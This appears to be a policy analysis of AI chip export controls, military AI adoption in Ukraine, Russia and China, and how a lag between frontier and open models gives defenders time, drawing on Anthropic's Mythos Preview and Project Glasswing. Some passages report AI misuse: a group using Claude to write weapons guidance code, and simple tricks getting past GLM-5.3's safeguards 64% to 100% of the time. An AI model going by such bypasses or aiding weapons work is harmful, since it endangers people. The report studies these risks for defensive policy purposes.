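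The Molniyas carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computing board for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian intelligence had found the same product in Russia's V2U drone and in a Shahed attack drone shot down in June 2025, as Khrystoforov reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025). In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found another in the S-71, a new cruise missile.

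HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the missile's board as a Jetson Orin NX, which performs up to 157 trillion operations a second. Assuming that this figure is for 8-bit numbers, as is usual for such boards, its score under the AI chip rule is at most

157 × 8 = 1,256.

The board's advertised speed gives it a score of 1,256, but its true score is probably about half that, because manufacturers usually advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip many calculations, and the rule doesn't count that shortcut. Even the higher figure is below 1,600, the lowest score at which a chip can fall under the rule, and well below the main licensing threshold of 4,800. To cover this board, the United States would have to lower the limit so far that it also covered ordinary gaming cards.

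A Russian buyer faces other obstacles besides the AI chip rule. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the boards in Russia, but also that it can't track them after sale and that many resellers offer used ones. The markings on the S-71's processor show that it was packaged in October 2025, so Russia got it within ten months of that date, more than three years into the full-scale war.

A board like this meets almost all of the 1990s Stanford study's criteria for an uncontrollable computer. It is small and cheap, dealers sell it, and it has a second-hand market. A smuggler also needs far fewer boards than a company needs AI chips to train a model, since each board can guide one weapon.

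Russia still depends on foreign parts. Ukrainian intelligence identified 35 components in the S-71, including a Chinese camera (ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026)). It estimates that Russia can't yet fully replace high-tech imports with its own products (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026)). Restrictions may raise Russia's costs or limit how many weapons it builds, but they haven't denied it the capability. Cheaper boards might also be enough. Most Ukrainian developers use the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, according to Euromaidan Press.

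### What the Chinese military asks for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying many inexpensive ideas to see which work.

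In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms company Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters couldn't verify this claim or establish whether all the products existed.

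Later requests show a similar range. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, and another that wanted it to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. An open-weight model is probably already good enough for the first unit's work, but the cyber unit has more reason to want the newest model it can get.

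Some Chinese officers doubt that DeepSeek suits the battlefield. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites experts at an artillery academy who think R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles. They reportedly consider V3 more compact, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. The small distilled versions would suit a drone better.

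The PLA and its suppliers use both American and Chinese chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which researchers at the PLA's main technical university and seven defence-linked universities cited Nvidia's A100. The same universities filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The applications don't show when the universities got the hardware, some of which they may have bought before the export ban. A PLA colonel who runs a research centre told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI work "to some degree".

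Studies from 2026 show that the demand continued. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, using a count by the data company WireScreen, reports that PLA units and academies sought particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or A800. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, summarises the same research as showing that the PLA "continued acquiring" Nvidia chips. This slightly overstates the finding, because The Wire China notes that the records don't show whether controlled chips arrived.

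C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found contracts under which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip.

Even small purchases of restricted chips can do harm, because many military projects need very few. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in saying so, calls it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China has plenty of its own chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models take up 204 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of three 80-gigabyte H100s. A control that stopped 90% of smuggled chips could badly hurt a company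 building a training cluster and still let this laboratory get the chips it needed.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls can slow the PLA indirectly. Commercial laboratories, not the government, make China's best models, so anything that slows those laboratories also slows the PLA, which adopts their models. This argument is persuasive for tasks on which a newer model is much better. But the PLA already has models that work for translation and sorting images, and chip controls can't take those away.

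### Why access is not enough

Armies that can get the same boards and models may still differ in how well they use them. One explanation is the adoption-capacity theory that the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money required depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian firms already make the technology. Armed forces change more easily if they spend heavily on experiments, define their purpose broadly and are young enough to have few entrenched interests.

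Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost very little, but many older militant groups never adopted it because it didn't fit how they were organised.

AI guidance for drones is cheap and uses civilian parts, so under Horowitz's theory it should spread quickly, and organisation should determine who benefits most. The war in Ukraine largely fits this prediction. Both sides have the technology, and Ukraine's German-designed Vector reconnaissance drones also use Jetson boards. But Ukraine created a separate drone branch of its armed forces, let private developers train models on military data, and connected its sensors through a shared system called Delta. An analyst told Euromaidan Press that Russia was still trying to build an equivalent. Russia's strength is central production, which lets it make a chosen design in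 large numbers.

Adoption also took longer than the gap between rival AI models. Russia began using drones with machine vision in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukraine's large-scale use began only in 2025, even though both armies were fighting for survival or conquest and had every reason to hurry. An army's total wait is roughly

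time until use = lag in getting the technology + time to adopt it.

Suppose the leader's army takes three years to adopt a new capability and the follower's takes two. If the follower gets the capability eight months after the leader, its soldiers will still be using it four months before the leader's.

China is harder to judge. The PLA's small, quick purchases look like the experimentation that Horowitz thinks makes adoption easier. But Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA wants AI advice for commanders partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Weak officers may also be bad at noticing when the software is wrong, so this could fail, but nobody outside the PLA can test that in peacetime.

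In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that adopting a technology widely matters more to a country than reaching the frontier first. Wide adoption, he argues, takes a broad supply of ordinary engineers and institutions that train them and connect them to research. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but in Ding's account the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained more mechanical engineers and used machine tools more widely. Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armies in *Engines of Power* (2023), using the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, and favour countries with a strong civilian base in them.

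Ukraine's experience suggests that civilian software skills can transfer to military use. Respeecher, a start-up that had made artificial voices for Hollywood, adapted its software to tell drones from cruise missiles by their sound. At least 200 Ukrainian companies are working on military AI, and much of that work is ordinary engineering. The head of Vermeer, which makes navigation systems for Ukrainian drones, told Euromaidan Press that matching the terrain was only one part, alongside "35 other things that need to work well".

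Russia fits Ding's argument less well, because it can't make the boards but has still built weapons around them. But a small team can do that for one narrow function, and Ding's claim is about gains across an army or an economy over decades, so a war of less than five years can't settle it.

A group in Yemen used Anthropic's Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for weapons, including a rocket that it test-fired. The test appears to have failed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The public account doesn't explain why, but even with one of the world's leading AI models, the group apparently didn't get a working rocket from that test.

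The two theories differ most over a country with widespread civilian skills and a rigid army. Ding would expect the army to benefit eventually, while Horowitz would expect that to depend on whether it could reorganise. China may be such a country. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching human-level AI first. So far the evidence is mixed. Private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown found, but in a broader set of 2,857 AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, CSET found that eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or defence research institutions.

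### When "good enough" depends on the opponent

Older capability may stop being enough, because an enemy will try to raise the level of performance required. In the Russia-Ukraine war, jamming made remote-controlled drones unreliable, so both sides added machine vision. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and covered them with tyres so that vision software wouldn't recognise them.

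In Anthropic's simulations, the best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car 80% of the time. That fell to 47% when the car was moving at road speed and to 8% when its colour blended into the background. No model could reliably handle camouflage, decoys or a driver who took evasive action. Guidance software that is good enough now may therefore be useless within months if the enemy adopts such countermeasures, and the army that can improve its software faster would then have the advantage.

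A small difference in quality can also have a large effect when forces fight each other directly. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still firing:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Under Lanchester's square law, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout a battle, where A and B are the numbers of units each side has left, and a and b are the rates at which each side's units destroy the other's. If both sides start with 1,000 drones and side A's are 20% more effective, side A still has about 408 when side B has none.

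Because the same equation squares numbers but not quality, B could have fought to a draw with 1,095 drones, less than 10% more. Even if A's drones were four times as effective, B would need only twice as many. Real battles rarely follow the model closely, since forces retreat, hide and run out of ammunition. Still, a follower that can mass-produce cheap drones could make up for older software with numbers, and China probably makes drones more cheaply than anyone.

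Extra numbers help less in cyber operations. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it until the defender finds and repairs it, and a thousand copies of a model that can't find the flaw may be useless. Kimi K3 failed to take over a single browser in the British and American government tests, which would be a serious handicap in such a contest. The capability each side needs depends on what the other side's model can find, so a lead of a few months matters more than it does for guiding a drone into a parked truck.

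## What the delay can be used for

Export controls can lengthen the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, so their value depends partly on what people do in that time. Suppose a new AI model makes it much easier to hack into power stations, and anyone will be able to get a similar model in six months. The power companies then have six months to fix their systems. If they do nothing, the delay only postpones the attacks.

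### The case for preparing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest part of AI to regulate, because large data centres are hard to hide and few companies make the chips. It acknowledges that falling costs gradually weaken controls on any fixed level of performance, but not on the frontier, as long as the best models need enormous clusters. One possible reason it discusses for slowing AI down is to let safety research and the rest of society catch up.

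In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues focus on how society can catch up. They describe a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Export controls slow the spread. Once a capability has spread, adaptation can still prevent or limit the later steps. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away secrets. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to spot such emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that a thief can't trust what he steals.

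In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, named this interval the "adaptation buffer". She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks this would fail because a capability that first needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so governments would have to watch more and more people to stop it from spreading. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil made anyone with enough land a suspect.

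Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Whether it is long enough depends on

spare time = warning + lag − preparation time,

where the warning is how far ahead of the first frontier model people know what is coming. With three months' warning, a six-month lag and twelve months of preparation, society is three months short. An export control that added three months to the lag would make up the difference, but so would better forecasting or faster preparation. Faster preparation also helps against attackers whom export controls don't affect, such as someone who steals the leader's model.

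### AI that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. The company kept it off general sale and gave it to defenders first. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at the start, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more on 2 June.

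People disagree about how large this head start was. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write code that exploits a flaw, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. If so, attackers with other models could already look for the same flaws, and the defenders' advantage was that few attackers could exploit the flaws they found.

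By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97, according to its public tally (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the patches. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all the findings. Another 2,096 flaws had reached a maintainer but had no confirmed fix. About 90% of the findings hadn't reached a maintainer, because people still have to check each report.

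Between the two counts, maintainers fixed about 30 flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the 2,096 they already knew about would take almost six years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers may fix the worst flaws first and don't always tell Anthropic when they have fixed one. Projects with more staff, such as Firefox, did better.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. Fasano and colleagues found that it too could build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives GLM-5.3 a score that may put it slightly below Mythos Preview. The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested the two models on three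 new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Defenders therefore had four to seven months, depending on which open model counts as the match.

The delay is about as long as an orderly repair takes. Under the software industry's usual timetable, which Anthropic follows, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw on 7 April and the maintainer finished a patch just before the deadline, in early July. Users would have had until about 20 August to install it before the details were published. GLM-5.3 came out that month. A flaw found in June could stay open until October.

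Large organisations often take longer than 45 days to install a patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and that 8% were still open after a year. Four to seven months is enough time for most organisations to install an existing patch, but finding a flaw, checking it, writing a patch and installing it would fit in that time only if each step went well.

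Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox this way. Once attackers have such a model, users can no longer safely take weeks to update.

A wave of critical flaws was disclosed in October, which people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that emergency responders were under strain and sees this as a sign of "the system working", because more people were fixing things. That seems fair, but much of that fixing happened after GLM-5.3 was available to attackers.

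Chip controls may have lengthened the delay by slowing Z.ai and Moonshot, though nobody knows by how much. Defenders could use the delay only because Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview first. If Anthropic had sold the model to the general public in April with weak safeguards, attackers could have used it that day, and the lag of Chinese models would hardly have mattered.

### Why the same delay is worth less in biology

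AI may also help people make dangerous pathogens, and the defences against those take longer to put in place. A company can copy a finished software patch to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials, then factories have to make it and nurses have to give it to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research.

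A simple model shows what this does to the value of a delay. Suppose defenders remove half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. After a lag of L months, the share left is

2^(−L/h).

If h is 2 months, roughly Verizon's figure for installing urgent patches, 12.5% of the weaknesses remain after a six-month lag. Two more months reduce that to about 6%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If h is 60 months, a guess for defences that take many years to build, the same two months reduce the share from 93% to 91%, a gain of 2 points. The extra time helps most when preparation takes about as long as the lag. If h is 4 months, the gain is 10 points, because less of the work is finished before the extra time starts than when h is 2 months.

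Two points of protection against a pandemic could save more lives than ten points of protection against hackers. But the model also overstates the protection gained in biology, because a vaccine protects nobody until it is finished.

Controls on large clusters may not delay biological AI much. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. A 2023 US executive order therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological data at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. Developers also can't watch for misuse of models that run on users' own machines, a problem that the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises about DeepSeek's models.

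A better model may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They suggest that governments may have to restrict such capabilities directly. Those restrictions would have to last a long time, in a field where short controls help least, and Toner's argument against indefinite controls applies there too.

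But some biological defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and governments can stockpile masks. Pilz et al. and Toner favour screening, which works even if the attacker has an excellent model. A six-month delay would help with this work.

### Designing controls to buy time

A control meant to gain time should apply where it can still cause a delay. Toner calls chip controls useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement", but much more realistic for limiting who can build a world-class cluster. Controls on large quantities of compute also affect few people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, and that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million. The November 2026 rule on overseas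 data centres takes this approach and sets its limit on the combined performance of a whole site. Such rules can delay the training of a new open-weight model, but they do little once its developer has published it.

Thresholds could also rise on a schedule. The computer limits of the 1990s stayed the same for years and then jumped, whereas Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year. If the United States had raised the AI chip threshold of 4,800 by 49% a year from October 2023, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how fast price-performance improves, the threshold would have reached about 15,900 in October 2026, just above the H200's score of 15,832. The H200 would then have gone on open sale ten months after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China. Both manufacturers and China's army could have planned for that date, and the threshold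 would have risen whether or not anyone had prepared.

Sastry and colleagues sketch a way to link the two. A government, or several together, would buy most of the best AI chips and release them in stages. Every six months it would check whether safety and society's defences had improved enough to release more. They present this as an idea to explore, and warn that it would raise the price of compute and give a few officials great power over a whole field.

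An expiry date is a milder way to force a review, because a control would lapse unless officials could show that it was still useful. The unused 2025 entry for model weights could have lapsed much sooner this way. But a rival might wait, or delay its own concessions, in the hope that the control will end.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes controls in layers: limits on the compute for training powerful models, limits on who can use a model and for what, and identity checks on customers who reach frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three should be harder than evading one, but the layers aren't independent. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids both the limits on use and the cloud checks. A buyer with a 50% chance of evading each layer would therefore evade all three more often than the 12.5% of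 the time expected if the layers were independent.

The layers also require cooperation from allies, as Chatham House stresses, because a customer refused in one country can rent from a data centre in another.

### Wasted time and other costs

Preparation may not happen just because there is time for it. An export control doesn't pay anyone to write patches, and the Glasswing figures suggest that a shortage of people was a bigger problem than a shortage of warnings. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, to prevent disaster, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. If a dangerous capability appeared every six months and each took 18 months to prepare for, society would be preparing for three at once.

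The leader may also use the time only to race ahead. Toner told Wiblin that there was "very little agreement" on what the US export controls were for. Jake Sullivan's aim in 2022 was the largest possible lead, which the US could achieve without a single hospital updating its software. Racing ahead does help defenders prepare, because they benefit from the newest models, as they did in Glasswing, but each advance also gives them more to prepare for.

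Some critics would put most of the effort into defence from the start. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for training frontier models, but much less of one for running a small model that already exists. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that relying too heavily on nonproliferation could weaken American security and American companies, and argues for making AI systems harder to misuse. These are good arguments against trying to withhold AI forever, but weaker ones against a short delay, unless the delay takes money or attention away from defence.

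Controls can also weaken other countries' trust in the United States. Chatham House says that changes in US policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, and that other countries are building their own AI systems partly because they can't rely on American ones. Published schedules and expiry dates might help, provided the government kept to them.

Lost sales are easier to estimate. If a control cost American companies $18 billion in sales, roughly what China spent on H20s, and added two months to the lag, each month of delay would cost $9 billion in sales. The true loss would be smaller, since chips cost money to make and other customers might buy them. Still, paying more people to check and fix software might gain the same two months for much less.
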